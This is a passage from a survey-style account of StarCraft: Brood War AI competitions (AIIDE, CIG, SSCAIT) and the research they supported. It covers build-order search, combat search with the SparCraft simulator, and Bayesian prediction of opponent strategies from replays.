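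The CIG competition usually took place shortly before AIIDE and received many of the same bots, so its organisers used some different rules to keep the results interesting. Mike Preuss of the Technical University of Dortmund led it from 2011 to 2013, with Tobias Mahlmann of the IT University of Copenhagen in the first year. The organisers did not require source code and kept the maps secret.

Secret maps test whether a bot can cope with unfamiliar terrain. UAlbertaBot, for example, had hand-written building locations for the AIIDE maps. According to Churchill, his team had to replace these with a general placement method before entering CIG.

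In 2011 the CIG organisers still ran every game by hand, on two computers. To save time, they randomly divided the ten bots into two groups of five, and the top two from each group advanced to a final group. The competition's page, CIG (2011), acknowledges that this was not entirely fair. Aiur was eliminated after winning 24 of its 40 games, while BroodwarBotQ advanced from the other group with 23 wins. The organisers had also planned a restricted, Terran-only game, but cancelled it because only one bot entered.

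CIG used the Tournament Manager in 2012, with mixed success. Bots crashed more than three times as often as at AIIDE, and the folders for saved files did not work properly.

Kyung-Joong Kim's group at Sejong University in Seoul took over in 2014. They required entrants to publish their source code that year, made it optional in 2015, and required it again from 2016. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016), a report on the first two years, says that most entrants agreed to publish in 2015 anyway. That year the organisers also let entrants submit more than one bot, and the Norwegian programmer Vegard Mella entered both a Zerg and a Terran version of tscmoo. This was controversial because one of an entrant's bots could deliberately lose to the other. Churchill reports that nobody found any sign of this.

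The Sejong group used 20 secret maps in 2014, but began announcing the maps in 2016 because bot authors had rarely used advance knowledge of them. For 2017 the group published a collection of maps and drew five from it at random. According to Bae, who posted the 2017 rules, the organisers noticed in May 2018, months after the results came out, that the source code of a bot named BigEyes was missing. Its author could not supply the code, so they disqualified the bot but left the published rankings unchanged.

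In 2016 the group tried a two-stage competition. In a single round robin, a bot can come first by beating weak opponents more reliably than its rivals, so the organisers sent only the better half of the bots to a final round robin. They deleted everything the bots had learned before starting the final.

Sources disagree on the format of the first stage. Čertický and colleagues describe two randomly chosen groups, while Čertický and Churchill (2017), in *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots*, describe one round robin of 16 bots and 11,988 games. The single round robin fits the game count much better, because 16 bots make 120 pairs, and 100 games per pair would total 12,000. Two groups of eight would make only 56 pairs, and each pair would have had to play about 214 games.

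The organisers returned to a single stage in 2017. Bot authors had apparently not adapted to the two-stage format, which had made little difference to the final results. For later years, the organisers considered the Swiss system used in board games, which pairs players with close scores and usually produces a similar ranking from fewer games.

### SSCAIT grows out of a university course

Michal Čertický taught an introductory artificial intelligence course at Comenius University in Bratislava, Slovakia. In 2011 he organised a tournament in which 50 of his students competed for extra points toward their grades. They played in ten groups of five, and the best 16 bots went on to an elimination stage. Churchill writes that software ran these games automatically, but Čertický told Paez in *How a "Starcraft" Tournament Unlocks Future of AI, According to its Founder*, "We ran all the games manually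 and had a lot of fun with it."

The students liked the tournament, so Čertický opened it to the public in 2012, though "Student" stayed in the name. The second edition had 52 bots, many of them still from his course, and each bot played every other bot once.

In 2012, the organisers also wrote scripts that could run games without supervision. These let them run a ladder, which ranks bots continuously, and stream its games around the clock. They got the idea from Krasimir Krastev, who wrote the bot Krasi0 and already ran an automated ladder for bots. From 2013, authors could upload a new version of their bot through a website at any time. The organisers switched to the Tournament Manager in 2014, after heavily modifying it to work with a ladder and their own databases.

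Authors who entered AIIDE or CIG submitted a bot once a year and later received a table of results and a collection of replays. On the ladder, they could upload a change, watch the bot play many kinds of opponents, and fix whatever went wrong.

An author might still have to wait a long time for a particular opponent, since the ladder ran only one game at a time. The organisers therefore began letting authors and viewers vote on which bots should play next. By 2017 authors were updating five or six bots a day, compared with at most two a week in 2015. Čertický and colleagues think the voting may have contributed to this increase, but the community was also growing, so it is hard to tell how much effect the voting had.

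Other changes made the stream more enjoyable to watch. A program moved the camera to the most interesting part of the map, and every weekend the organisers showed an hour or two of selected games with commentary. They also held informal tournaments lasting up to a day. Viewers and moderators usually chose the format and participants. The stream had about 811,000 views in twelve months on two websites, and the ladder had 70 active bots in 2017.

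The organisers added Elo ratings, the system used in chess, after viewers and bot authors requested them. A win over a strong opponent raises an Elo rating more than a win over a weak one. This suits a ladder where viewers choose the matches, because a bot's win percentage would depend heavily on which opponents it played.

By then the tournament had moved. Comenius and the Czech Technical University in Prague hosted it together for a time, and the Czech Technical University's Games and Simulations Research Group later organised it.

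In late December and January, the annual tournament replaced the ladder. All the bots first played a round robin, but only a bot written by a single student could win the student division, so students had a chance at a title despite playing against experienced programmers and teams. The bots with the most wins, whoever had written them, then played an elimination tournament for the mixed division. Eight bots qualified in the early years and 16 from 2016/17 at the latest.

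The 2017/18 edition was the largest, with 78 bots. Each bot played every other bot twice, for a total of 6,006 games in at most four weeks. The organisers ran the games one after another, so they had less than seven minutes per game on average. Wulibot, from the University of Southern California, won the student division with 124 wins in 154 games.

In that year's mixed division, a bot was eliminated after losing two matches, and matches were best of three, five or seven games. Facebook's CherryPi lost 0–3 to KillerBot in an early round, then beat it 4–2 in the final. Under the format of earlier years, the early loss would have eliminated CherryPi.

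An elimination tournament also rewards preparation for a particular opponent more than a long round robin does. LetaBot won the 2016/17 final with an early worker attack, one of several strategies its author had written for specific opponents.

### Entrants and games by year

The figures up to 2017 in this table come from Čertický and colleagues. The 2018 figures come from Churchill and Kelly's 2019 slides, *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results*. SSCAIT editions appear under the year they began.

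| Year | AIIDE bots | AIIDE games | CIG bots | CIG games | SSCAIT bots | SSCAIT games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 | 2,340 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 2012 | 10 | 8,279 | 10 | 4,050 | 52 | 1,326 |
| 2013 | 8 | 5,579 | 8 | 2,500 | 50 | 1,190 |
| 2014 | 18 | 10,251 | 13 | 4,680 | 42 | 861 |
| 2015 | 22 | 20,788 | 14 | 2,730 | 46 | 1,035 |
| 2016 | 21 | 18,882 | 18 | 14,787 | 46 | 1,980 |
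| 2017 | 28 | 41,580 | 20 | 23,750 | 78 | 6,006 |
| 2018 | 27 | 34,694 | 27 | 43,875 | 72 | 5,112 |

In a round robin, the number of bots n and the number of rounds r determine the number of games:

games = r × n(n − 1)/2

At AIIDE in 2017, 28 bots made 28 × 27/2 = 378 pairs. Each pair played once per round, so 110 rounds came to 41,580 games. The formula also exposes some errors in the published figures:

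- **CIG 2011.** The organisers' own results add up to 260 games: 100 in each group and 60 in the final. The 40 in the table is probably the number that each bot played in the first stage.
- **AIIDE 2013.** Churchill gives 5,597 games, and someone has probably swapped two digits in the journal's 5,579. Eight bots that played 200 games per pair would have reached 5,600.
- **CIG 2013.** Churchill gives 1,000 games and calls this a quarter of the previous year's total, which is about right. The journal article, of which he is a co-author, has 2,500. Eight bots make 28 pairs, and neither number is a multiple of 28, so the formula does not settle the matter.
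- **SSCAIT 2013.** Churchill writes that each pair played twice. Fifty bots would then have played 2,450 games. The 1,190 in the table is exactly what 35 bots would have played, so perhaps some of the entrants did not take part.
- **SSCAIT 2014.** Churchill again writes that each pair played twice, but 861 games is exactly one round for 42 bots.
- **SSCAIT 2016.** Čertický and Churchill count 45 bots in their text and 46 in their chart. Two rounds for 45 bots make exactly 1,980 games.

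From 2014 the AIIDE organisers re-entered old bots whose authors had not sent a new version, so the number of entrants does not directly measure how many people were writing bots. In 2017 the organisers re-entered every such bot that had won at least 30% of its games the year before. Of the 27 bots at AIIDE in 2018, eight were returning from 2017. Sixteen of the 27 had unaffiliated authors, eight came from universities, and three came from companies: Facebook, Samsung and the Chinese video site Bilibili.

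The other rules changed little in 2018. AIIDE counted 100 rounds on ten maps, according to *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*, a blog post about one of the bots. That many rounds should have produced 35,100 games, about 1% more than the official total. CIG played 125 rounds on five maps, and each of SSCAIT's 72 bots played every other bot twice.

### What a win percentage hides

UAlbertaBot finished fourth at AIIDE in 2015, even though it won more than half of its games against each of its 21 opponents. It won 80.2% of its games in total, while the winner, tscmoo, won 88.5%. UAlbertaBot played a random race in each game, and with one of the three races it could not beat some of the weaker bots, so it won only about two thirds of its games against them. Each opponent accounted for 1/21 of the final score. Losing a third of its games against three weak bots therefore lowered its score by 4.8 percentage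 points, as much as losing every game against one strong bot.

A bot can also win the competition despite usually losing to one of the others. Churchill and Kelly found a cycle among the top ten bots of AIIDE 2017, in which each bot beat the next and the seventh-placed bot beat the winner. Rankings of this kind depend on which bots enter, so a bot's win percentage drops if several opponents it usually beats are absent, even though it plays as well as before.

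The long tournaments reduced the role of luck, but not enough to separate the best bots. The top two at AIIDE in 2017 won 83.11% and 82.53% of almost 3,000 games each, a difference of 25 wins. If the games were independent, chance alone would typically shift each percentage by about 0.7 points, so the two bots could easily have finished in the opposite order.

Some losses came from crashes rather than poor play. The post *CIG 2018 what AIUR learned* reports that Aiur crashed in 318 of its 3,250 games at CIG in 2018. The rules counted each crash as a defeat, which lowered its win rate by up to 10 percentage points.

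Playing many games can also make a bot look more capable than it is. Farooq and colleagues point out that most bots could not adapt to an unfamiliar attack, so a bot with one surprising strategy could beat the same opponent repeatedly. A bot that wins 80% of several thousand games can beat the other programs in that competition, but it might still lose to an ordinary human player who has seen it play once.

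### What researchers gained

Authors built new bots from published code. By 2017 more than ten active bots had started from UAlbertaBot, including LetaBot, whose author adapted the 2012 version to play Terran. Tavares and colleagues built MegaBot from three complete bots by other people and had it choose one for each game, so they didn't have to write a competent player first.

Organisers re-entered old bots, which served as a benchmark, and Čertický and colleagues report that these bots did worse every year. Their decline is evidence of progress but probably overstates it. The 2013 version of UAlbertaBot won AIIDE that year and came seventh in 2014. By then, several authors had written strategies specifically to beat it, and published code and known opponents made this easier. Such strategies could improve a bot's results against UAlbertaBot without making it better at StarCraft in general.

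The competitions also generated thousands of replays within days, and researchers could use them to study the strengths and weaknesses of individual bots. Sejong University's *2018 Result* (2018) offers the replays and source code for the 2018 CIG competition, along with the files in which the bots recorded what they learned.

Researchers could also run their own experiments with the competing bots. In *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft*, Šustr, Malý and Čertický (2018) packaged Brood War with the additional software that different bots needed, so that it would run on many kinds of computers. Their scripts could download the latest version of any SSCAIT bot and start a game against it. A researcher could test a new method against dozens of opponents on one machine and give both sides the same processor time and memory.

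Lecturers also taught with StarCraft outside Čertický's course, at Berkeley, Washington State University, Alberta and the Czech Technical University, and the Technical University of Delft opened a course on StarCraft bots for more than 200 students. Čertický told Paez that most early SSCAIT entries followed fixed rules, but that entrants later turned to planning, genetic algorithms and neural networks, and that each year more bots improved by playing.

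## Planning by search and simulated combat

Churchill and Buro wanted a bot to make some of its decisions during the game by looking ahead instead of following prewritten rules. No program could search all of StarCraft, so they and other researchers searched smaller parts of it: build order, unit control in a single battle, and squad movement around the map.

### The fastest build order

Programmers wrote the build orders for early bots by hand, one for each plan. In *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (2011), Churchill and Buro replaced these lists with a planner that takes a goal, such as two Dragoons, and looks for the quickest way to reach it from the current position. Kovarsky and Buro had already studied how to order actions that can run at the same time in *A First Look at Build-Order Optimization in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2006). Most other planners of this kind were built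 for the simpler game Wargus, and they either took too long to run or produced slow build orders.

The planner describes a position by the current time, what the player has, when anything busy will be free, what is under construction, and how many workers are gathering each resource. An action has a duration and a list of conditions. Training a Dragoon, for example, takes 600 frames in the planner's model. It requires a Cybernetics Core, occupies a Gateway (the Protoss barracks) until it finishes, and uses 125 minerals, 50 gas and 2 supply (the capacity for army units and workers).

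Churchill and Buro simplified the economy. Every worker brings in 0.045 minerals or 0.07 gas per frame, averages they took from professional games. Three workers go to each gas plant, and each new building takes an extra 96 frames to account for the worker's walk to the site.

An action is legal if everything it requires exists or is on the way, and if the player will eventually be able to pay for it without giving any other order. A player can therefore plan a Zealot while the Gateway is still under construction. The planner then jumps straight to the moment when the action becomes possible:

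S′ = Do(Sim(S, When(S, a)), a)

The function When calculates how long the player must wait in position S before action a can start. Sim runs the economy forward by that time, and Do starts the action and deducts its cost. The planner never has to consider waiting as a separate move, because saving up resources cannot bring a fixed goal closer. This makes the search much shallower, since two minutes of play contain 2,880 frames but perhaps only 20 orders. If two orders can start at the same moment, the planner tries them in only one sequence because the result is the same either way.

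The search method is depth-first branch and bound. The planner follows one sequence of orders until it reaches the goal and notes the finishing time. Then it backs up and tries alternatives, dropping any that cannot beat the best time so far. To judge this, it adds the time already used to a lower bound on the time still needed. It calculates two such bounds and uses the larger:

- **Technology.** Some steps must follow one another, so the planner adds up the durations of those that the player has not yet started.
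- **Resources.** The planner works out how long the player would need just to gather the cost of the goal.

Neither bound is ever too high, so the planner cannot discard the best plan. If it runs out of time, it returns the best plan it has found so far.

### Two Zealots by hand

Suppose a Protoss player wants two Zealots as soon as possible. The player starts with 50 minerals and four Probes, the Protoss workers. Brood War's standard costs are:

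| Item | Minerals | Frames | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 50 | 300 | Main building |
| Pylon | 100 | 450 | Nothing |
| Gateway | 150 | 900 | Pylon |
| Zealot | 100 | 600 | Gateway |

Four Probes bring in 4 × 0.045 = 0.18 minerals per frame. The simplest plan goes as follows:

1. The player needs 50 more minerals for a Pylon, which takes 50/0.18 = 278 frames. With the walk, the Pylon is ready at frame 278 + 96 + 450 = 824.
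2. The next 150 minerals take 833 frames, so the player can order the Gateway at frame 1,111. It is ready at frame 2,107.
3. By then the player has 179 minerals and starts the first Zealot, which is ready at frame 2,707.
4. The Gateway is now free for the second Zealot, which is ready at frame 3,307, after about 2 minutes and 18 seconds.

The planner can now drop any plan that cannot finish sooner than the best one found so far. A Pylon, a Gateway and a Zealot must be built one after another, which takes at least 450 + 900 + 600 = 1,950 frames. The planner can therefore drop every plan that reaches frame 1,357 without having started a Pylon, however many Probes the player has by then.

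A second Gateway would let the player train both Zealots at once, but it costs another 150 minerals. Four Probes need 833 frames to gather that much, more than the 600 frames the second Gateway could save. More Probes would help, but each takes 300 frames to make and another 1,111 to gather the minerals it cost. The best plan with two Gateways starts with two extra Probes and finishes at frame 3,413, about four seconds after the simplest plan, which is the fastest.

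It would also be a bad way to play, because the player still has only four workers after more than two minutes. The planner optimizes only for the goal it is given, so the goal has to include workers if the player wants an economy. Churchill and Buro left the choice of goals to people, and UAlbertaBot sets them with hand-written rules. During a Zealot rush, for example, the next goal is always a few more Zealots than the bot has.

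### Comparison with expert players

To test the planner, Churchill and Buro took 520 Protoss build orders from 100 replays of professional and other high-level games. They recorded what each player had made by a certain time, including workers, and gave this to the planner as its goal. The planner planned at most two minutes ahead at a time.

For build orders that had taken the human less than 250 seconds, the planner was at least as fast in 90% of cases, and at least 3% faster in three quarters of them. In 90% of cases, planning took no more than 1.5% of the time needed to carry out the plan, so a bot could easily plan during a game. The planner did worse on build orders of 250 to 500 seconds, where a quarter of its versions were more than 4% slower than the human's and a tenth were more than 9% slower. Planning could also take 18% of the plan's length. Churchill and Buro reduced this to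 about 10% by letting the planner order some units in pairs, as professionals often do, with almost no effect on the quality of these longer plans.

The comparison favours the planner, which knew the final goal from the start and did not have to scout or react to an opponent, while the human may have changed plans along the way. It still shows that a program could carry out an expert's plan about as quickly as the expert. According to Churchill's doctoral thesis, *Heuristic Search Techniques for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2016), UAlbertaBot used the planner from 2011 and was the first bot to plan its build orders by search in a competition. The group later released the planner as BOSS, the Build-Order Search System.

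### Looking ahead in a battle

A program that controls units in battle has to account for the opponent, whom a build-order planner can ignore. Chess programs traditionally do this with alpha-beta search, which tries each move and each reply, but skips replies that can no longer change the decision. This method assumes that players take turns and that every move lasts one turn. In a StarCraft battle, both sides can act in the same frame, and a unit that has just fired must reload before firing again. If the program treated every frame as a turn, most of its search would cover frames in which no unit could act.

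In *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios*, Churchill, Saffidine and Buro (2012) adapted alpha-beta search to moves of different lengths. Their version, Alpha-Beta Considering Durations, records when each unit can next move or attack and always jumps to the earliest of these times. If an enemy Marine can act at frame 12 and the program's Dragoon at frame 30, the search skips to frame 12 and considers the Marine's possible actions.

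When both sides can act at once, the search lets one choose first but delays the effects until the other has chosen. Otherwise, if two badly damaged units could kill each other, whichever the program happened to consider first would survive. The side that chooses second still has an unfair advantage because it can respond to the other's choice, so the search reduces this by switching the order each time. The result is only an approximation of perfect play. Furtak and Buro showed in 2010 that even when no unit can move, working out who survives is PSPACE-hard, so no known method stays fast as battles grow.

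The program cannot search to the end of a battle, so it has to score unfinished positions. Kovarsky and Buro (2005), in *Heuristic Search Applied to Abstract Combat Games*, had proposed multiplying each unit's remaining health, hp, by the damage it does per frame, dpf. A variant uses the square root of health:

score = Σ √hp(u) · dpf(u) over the program's units − Σ √hp(u) · dpf(u) over the enemy's units

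Because of the square root, a side scores higher when damage is spread over its units. Two Marines with 20 health each together contribute 2 × √20 = 8.9 times a single Marine's damage rate, while one Marine with 40 health contributes only √40 = 6.3 times. This makes sense because two damaged Marines still fire twice as often as one healthy Marine.

Neither formula accounts for speed or weapon range. Churchill and colleagues therefore also tried playouts, in which the program simulates the rest of the battle with both sides following a fixed script, then scores the result. Their best script, No-Overkill-Attack-Value, has each unit shoot at the enemy that deals the most damage per remaining health point, skipping enemies that other units' shots will already kill.

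They tested the three scoring methods in simulated battles with two to eight units on each side. The search had 5 milliseconds for each decision. A score of 1 means that it won every battle, and a draw counts as half a win:

| Scoring method | Average against seven scripts | Against the best script |
|---|---|---|
| Health × damage rate | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| √health × damage rate | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Playout | 0.92 | 0.87 |

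With a poor scoring method, the search lost to a good script that did not look ahead. When Churchill and colleagues gave the search the identity of the opponent's script, it scored at least 0.95 against every script. Most bots of the time controlled their units with scripts like these.

### The SparCraft simulator

Researchers could not set up trial positions in the real game, so Churchill and Buro wrote a simulator called SparCraft for these searches. *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft* (2013) reports that SparCraft can process millions of unit actions per second, while BWAPI reaches about 800 frames per second at most.

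SparCraft copies each unit's health, weapons, armour, speed and upgrades from the real game. It leaves out fog of war, spells, and units that carry others, such as transports and Carriers. Units reach full speed instantly and can walk through each other. Churchill and Buro left out collisions because finding each unit a path around the others would make the simulator much slower.

### Choosing a script for each unit

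Alpha-beta does not scale to large armies. If each of ten units has eight possible moves, there are 8¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. In 2013, Churchill and Buro proposed portfolio greedy search, which chooses among a few scripts for each unit instead of among all its moves. In their experiments, one script was No-Overkill-Attack-Value and the other was a kiting script, which makes a unit retreat from the nearest enemy while it reloads. The search works as follows:

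1. It simulates the battle once with each script controlling all its units, and starts from the better one. It chooses a starting script for the enemy in the same way.
2. It takes the first unit, simulates the battle with each script for that unit, and keeps the better result. The other units' scripts stay the same.
3. It does the same for every other unit in turn.
4. It gives each unit the order that its chosen script produces for the current moment.

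Ten units with two scripts each still allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Because the search changes one unit's script at a time, a pass takes only 10 × 2 = 20 simulated battles. But the search can miss a plan that works only if two units change scripts together.

The 2013 experiments also included a version of UCT, the Monte Carlo method that researchers had already used for battles in Wargus. UCT repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

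average score + K√(ln N / n)

where n is how often it has tried the move and N is how often it has reached the position. The second term is large for moves that it has rarely tried, and K, which Churchill and Buro set to 1.6, controls how much this matters. They gave UCT the same treatment of durations and simultaneous moves as alpha-beta. They also replaced UCT's usual random playouts with scripted ones, because units that move at random rarely meet and the battle may never end.

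All three methods had 40 milliseconds per decision and won every battle against the scripts. Churchill and Buro then played them against each other, with 500 battles for each army size. In the more realistic battles, the two armies started out of each other's range, and the scores were:

| Units on each side | Portfolio search against alpha-beta | Portfolio search against UCT | UCT against alpha-beta |
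|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Alpha-beta was best in small battles, where it could examine a useful share of the possible moves. It had little chance in large ones, because Churchill and Buro had to limit both tree searches to 20 combined moves per position. Without this limit, the searches often failed to get past the first move. Most matches were close when the armies started mixed together, because nearly every unit already had enemies in range and clever movement made little difference.

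The 40-millisecond limit was generous for a method meant for competitions, since it is almost a whole frame and a bot has other things to calculate. But in the largest battles, with 50 units on each side, a full pass from separated starting positions took about 390 milliseconds. The search therefore had to stop early, and many units kept the script it had initially chosen for the whole army.

### Moving squads between regions

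A bot must also decide where to send its army, which battle search does not cover. In *Game-Tree Search over High-Level Game States in RTS Games* (2014), Uriarte and Ontañón simplified the position enough to search several minutes ahead by grouping units into squads and dividing the map into regions. A typical move sends a squad to a neighbouring region. They tried both alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search, the family that includes UCT. Their companion paper, *High-Level Representations for Game-Tree Search in RTS Games*, compares several such simplifications, which differ in what they keep and in how many moves they leave to consider. LetaBot also used Monte Carlo tree search to plan its squads' movements.

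Uriarte and Ontañón had built their planner into their own bot, which made it hard for others to reuse. *StarAlgo* (Viazovskyi and Čertický, 2018) turned the method into a library that any bot could use. It represents the map as a graph, with a node for each region and a link between neighbouring regions if units can walk between them. One map in the paper has 20 regions, five of which only flyers can reach. When opposing squads meet in a region, a simple combat simulation decides the outcome. The library scores a position by the units each side has left, weighted by the points StarCraft awards for killing them.

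Viazovskyi and Čertický tested the library in UAlbertaBot against StarCraft's built-in computer player, in 160 games without fog of war. The bot won 50% of its games with Monte Carlo search and 23.7% with Negamax, a simpler method like those used in chess programs. They did not report UAlbertaBot's results with its usual squad control, so the test does not show whether the library improved the bot. Winning half its games against the built-in player with the whole map visible was unimpressive for a bot in 2018.

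### From the simulator to the real game

All these searches depend on a model of StarCraft that people built without seeing its source code. If the model is wrong, a search can choose a move that works only in the simulator. More computing time does not fix this, and the search may even favour such moves because the simulator overrates them.

In his thesis, Churchill tested alpha-beta search against the built-in computer player in eight small battles in the real game, running each battle 200 times. The search won every simulated battle but scored 0.84 in the real ones, compared with averages of 0.53 and 0.29 for the two scripts he tested. Kiting was almost perfect when slow or short-range enemies attacked ranged units, but it failed in battles between equal armies, where constant movement wasted shots. The search did well in both kinds of battle.

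Some of the losses came from timing. StarCraft cancels an attack if the unit receives a new order before its shot has done damage. BWAPI does not report exactly when the damage occurs, so Churchill had to estimate the timing from the game's animation files. A Dragoon, for example, needed 7 frames to finish its attack before it could safely move.

Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve (2017), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, carried out the first test of portfolio greedy search in the real game. It had 10 milliseconds per decision. They compared it with simple scripts and with a neural network that had learned unit control by reinforcement learning, playing 1,000 battles of each kind against enemies that attacked the closest unit:

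| Battle | Portfolio search, simulated | Portfolio search, real game | Best simple script, real game | Neural network, real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots on each side | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 5 Marines on each side | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 15 Marines against 16 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The scripts in the fourth column gave their orders directly to the game, without going through SparCraft.

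Collisions explain much of this pattern. In the battle of 15 Marines against 16, the simulated Marines won by retreating one at a time when damaged, so that healthy ones took their place. In the real game, they ran into each other. Wraiths fly and do not collide, so SparCraft models them much better, and the search outperformed everything else in the Wraith battles. But most of that success came from kiting. A kiting script that ran through SparCraft scored 0.88, nearly as high as the full search.

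Churchill and colleagues also tested a simple script that attacks the closest enemy, running it both directly and through SparCraft. With five Marines on each side, it scored 0.94 directly but only 0.42 through the simulator. The script does not search, so the difference must come from SparCraft's errors and from the translation of its orders into the real game.

SparCraft does not simulate turning, so it makes units wait for a fixed time between moving and shooting. Changing this delay from 6 to 8 frames changed the search's score by 0.32 in the battle between groups of five Marines, but had no noticeable effect in the other battles. Giving the search up to 40 milliseconds instead of 10 hardly improved its results.

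### Deciding whether to fight

By 2016, UAlbertaBot still did not use search to control its units in competitions, but it relied heavily on SparCraft to decide whether to attack or retreat. Many human players wait until they have a certain number of soldiers before they attack. UAlbertaBot instead sent each new soldier towards the enemy immediately and used SparCraft to simulate the coming battle. The army went on if the simulation predicted a win, and retreated to wait for reinforcements if it predicted a loss.

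Deciding whether to retreat requires a much less accurate simulation than controlling individual units. To control a Marine, a program must predict where it will be and when it can fire, almost to the frame. To decide whether to retreat, it only has to predict which army will win, and a moderate error changes that prediction only if the armies are close in strength. In the battle of 15 Marines against 16, SparCraft wrongly predicted that the smaller army would always lose if it attacked the closest enemy. In the real game, the smaller army scored 0.81 with that tactic.

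In *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2*, Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand (2012) predicted the winners of battles using rough models that ignored positions and movement. Their most detailed model used only health, armour, damage, whether a unit fights at a distance, and bonus damage against certain types of unit. They tested it on 12 pairings of armies, each of which fought ten times in the game without anyone controlling individual units. One army won more often in ten of the pairings, and the model picked that army in seven of them. In the other three, it underestimated Terran armies with siege tanks, whose long range and fixed firing positions are hard to represent in such a model.

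Churchill writes that the simulation greatly improved UAlbertaBot's fighting when the group added it in 2012. He does not report a test of the same bot with and without it, and competition results cannot isolate its effect because the bot also received two new strategies that year, both of which proved weak. His judgement is still plausible, because soldiers that a bot sends out one by one will often meet a much larger army, and even a rough simulation can show that they should turn back.

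## Learning from human games and guessing what the opponent hides

A bot that simulates a coming battle has to know which enemy units it will meet, but the fog of war hides most of them. Experienced players can infer much of what they cannot see, and from 2008 researchers used replays to give programs some of this skill. Fan websites offered thousands of replays of games played by professionals and strong amateurs.

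### Predicting a strategy from the first buildings

Weber and Mateas (2009), in *A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction*, collected 5,493 replays of two-player games and used an existing tool to turn the recorded commands into readable logs. They then reduced each player's game to a feature vector, which lists the time when the player first produced each type of unit, building and upgrade, or 0 if the player had not produced it. A Protoss vector has 56 entries. One Zerg player's vector included 2:42 for a second Hatchery, 3:07 for a Spawning Pool, 4:23 for a Zergling, 5:48 for a Lair and 0 for a Queen.

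Weber and Mateas labelled the strategies with hand-written rules based on the order in which a player built certain advanced buildings. If a Protoss player's first such building was a Stargate, which produces flyers, the label was "fast air". If it was a Robotics Facility, the label depended on the next building. A Support Bay meant "Reaver", after a slow artillery unit, and an Observatory meant "standard". Each race had six strategies. Games that fitted no rule were labelled "unknown", which happened for 22% of Protoss players facing another Protoss.

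The researchers wanted to recognise a strategy before the decisive building appeared. To imitate a game at minute five, they set every later entry to 0, in the training games as well as the test games. They compared four standard classifiers:

- **k-NN** gives a game the label of the most similar games in the collection.
- **NNge** first groups similar games together, then compares a new game with the groups.
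- **J48** is a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the times.
- **LogitBoost** adds up 100 simple predictors, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

They also tested a state lattice, a graph of the orders in which players put up their buildings, without the times. Hsieh and Sun had used one in 2008, in what Robertson and Watson (2014), in *An Improved Dataset and Extraction Process for StarCraft AI*, believe to be the first published work on extracting data from StarCraft replays. The overall precision, meaning the share of predictions that were right, was:

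| Classifier | At 5 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| NNge | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| J48 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| LogitBoost | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| State lattice | 0.56 | 0.58 |

During the first eight minutes, the learned classifiers also outperformed the labelling rules, which cannot assign a strategy until the decisive building exists. The classifiers were therefore predicting strategies in advance. Their accuracy varied by matchup. At five minutes, NNge correctly predicted the strategies of 91% of Terran players facing Zerg, but only 49% of Protoss players facing Protoss. Some of the high scores reflect a lack of variety. In games between two Zerg players, more than 70% of players used the same Mutalisk opening, so always guessing that opening would come fairly close to NNge's score of 0.83.

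To imitate the fog of war, Weber and Mateas shifted the times at random, as if a scout had arrived late, or erased some entries. The precision of the learned classifiers fell steadily as more entries went missing, while the state lattice was no better than random guessing once 20% were gone. Real fog is probably harder to deal with, because a scout that dies at the entrance to a base misses everything behind it rather than a random fifth of the buildings. The vector also uses 0 for both a building that does not exist and one that nobody has seen, which are very different situations for a player.

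### How a scouted building changes the odds

Probabilistic models can distinguish the two cases using Bayes' rule. They multiply the prior probability of each explanation by how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true, then compare the results.

Take an example with invented numbers. Before scouting, a player expects 30% of opponents to rush and 70% to expand. After three minutes, the scout finds a second Barracks. Suppose that 80% of rushing players have one by then, but only 20% of expanding players. The comparison is

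rush : expansion = 0.30 × 0.80 : 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.24 : 0.14

so the probability of a rush has risen from 30% to 0.24/0.38 = 63%.

Failing to find something is also evidence. Suppose every expanding player has started a second base by now, and the scout has checked 60% of the places where it could be without finding it. The scout would miss an expanding player's base 40% of the time, so the odds of a rush against an expansion become 0.24 : 0.14 × 0.40, and the probability of a rush rises to 81%. If the scout had checked only 10% of the places, it would have risen to 66%.

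### Bayesian models of buildings and units

Gabriel Synnaeve, a doctoral student in Grenoble, and Pierre Bessière built several models of this kind for their bot BroodwarBotQ. Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, estimated everything an opponent had built so far. They called this set of buildings a build tree, and found 346 different ones for Protoss, 810 for Terran and 261 for Zerg in the replays. For each build tree b, the model stores a bell curve of the times at which players had it. If the time is t and the scouts have seen the buildings o, then

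P(b | t, o) ∝ P(t | b) · P(b) if b contains every building in o, and 0 otherwise.

Synnaeve and Bessière gave every build tree the same starting probability, P(b), so once a scout's report has ruled some out, the relative probabilities of the rest depend only on the game time. A sighting of a Cybernetics Core, for example, rules out every build tree without one. A Core requires a Gateway, so all the remaining build trees contain a Gateway, even if no scout has seen it.

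They tested the model by hiding buildings at random. The error in this table is the average number of buildings that the model's best guess wrongly included or left out. The last column shows how many buildings ahead the model could predict with an error of at most one:

| Buildings hidden | Error in the current build tree | Buildings predicted ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
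| 80% | 1.13 | 0.16 |

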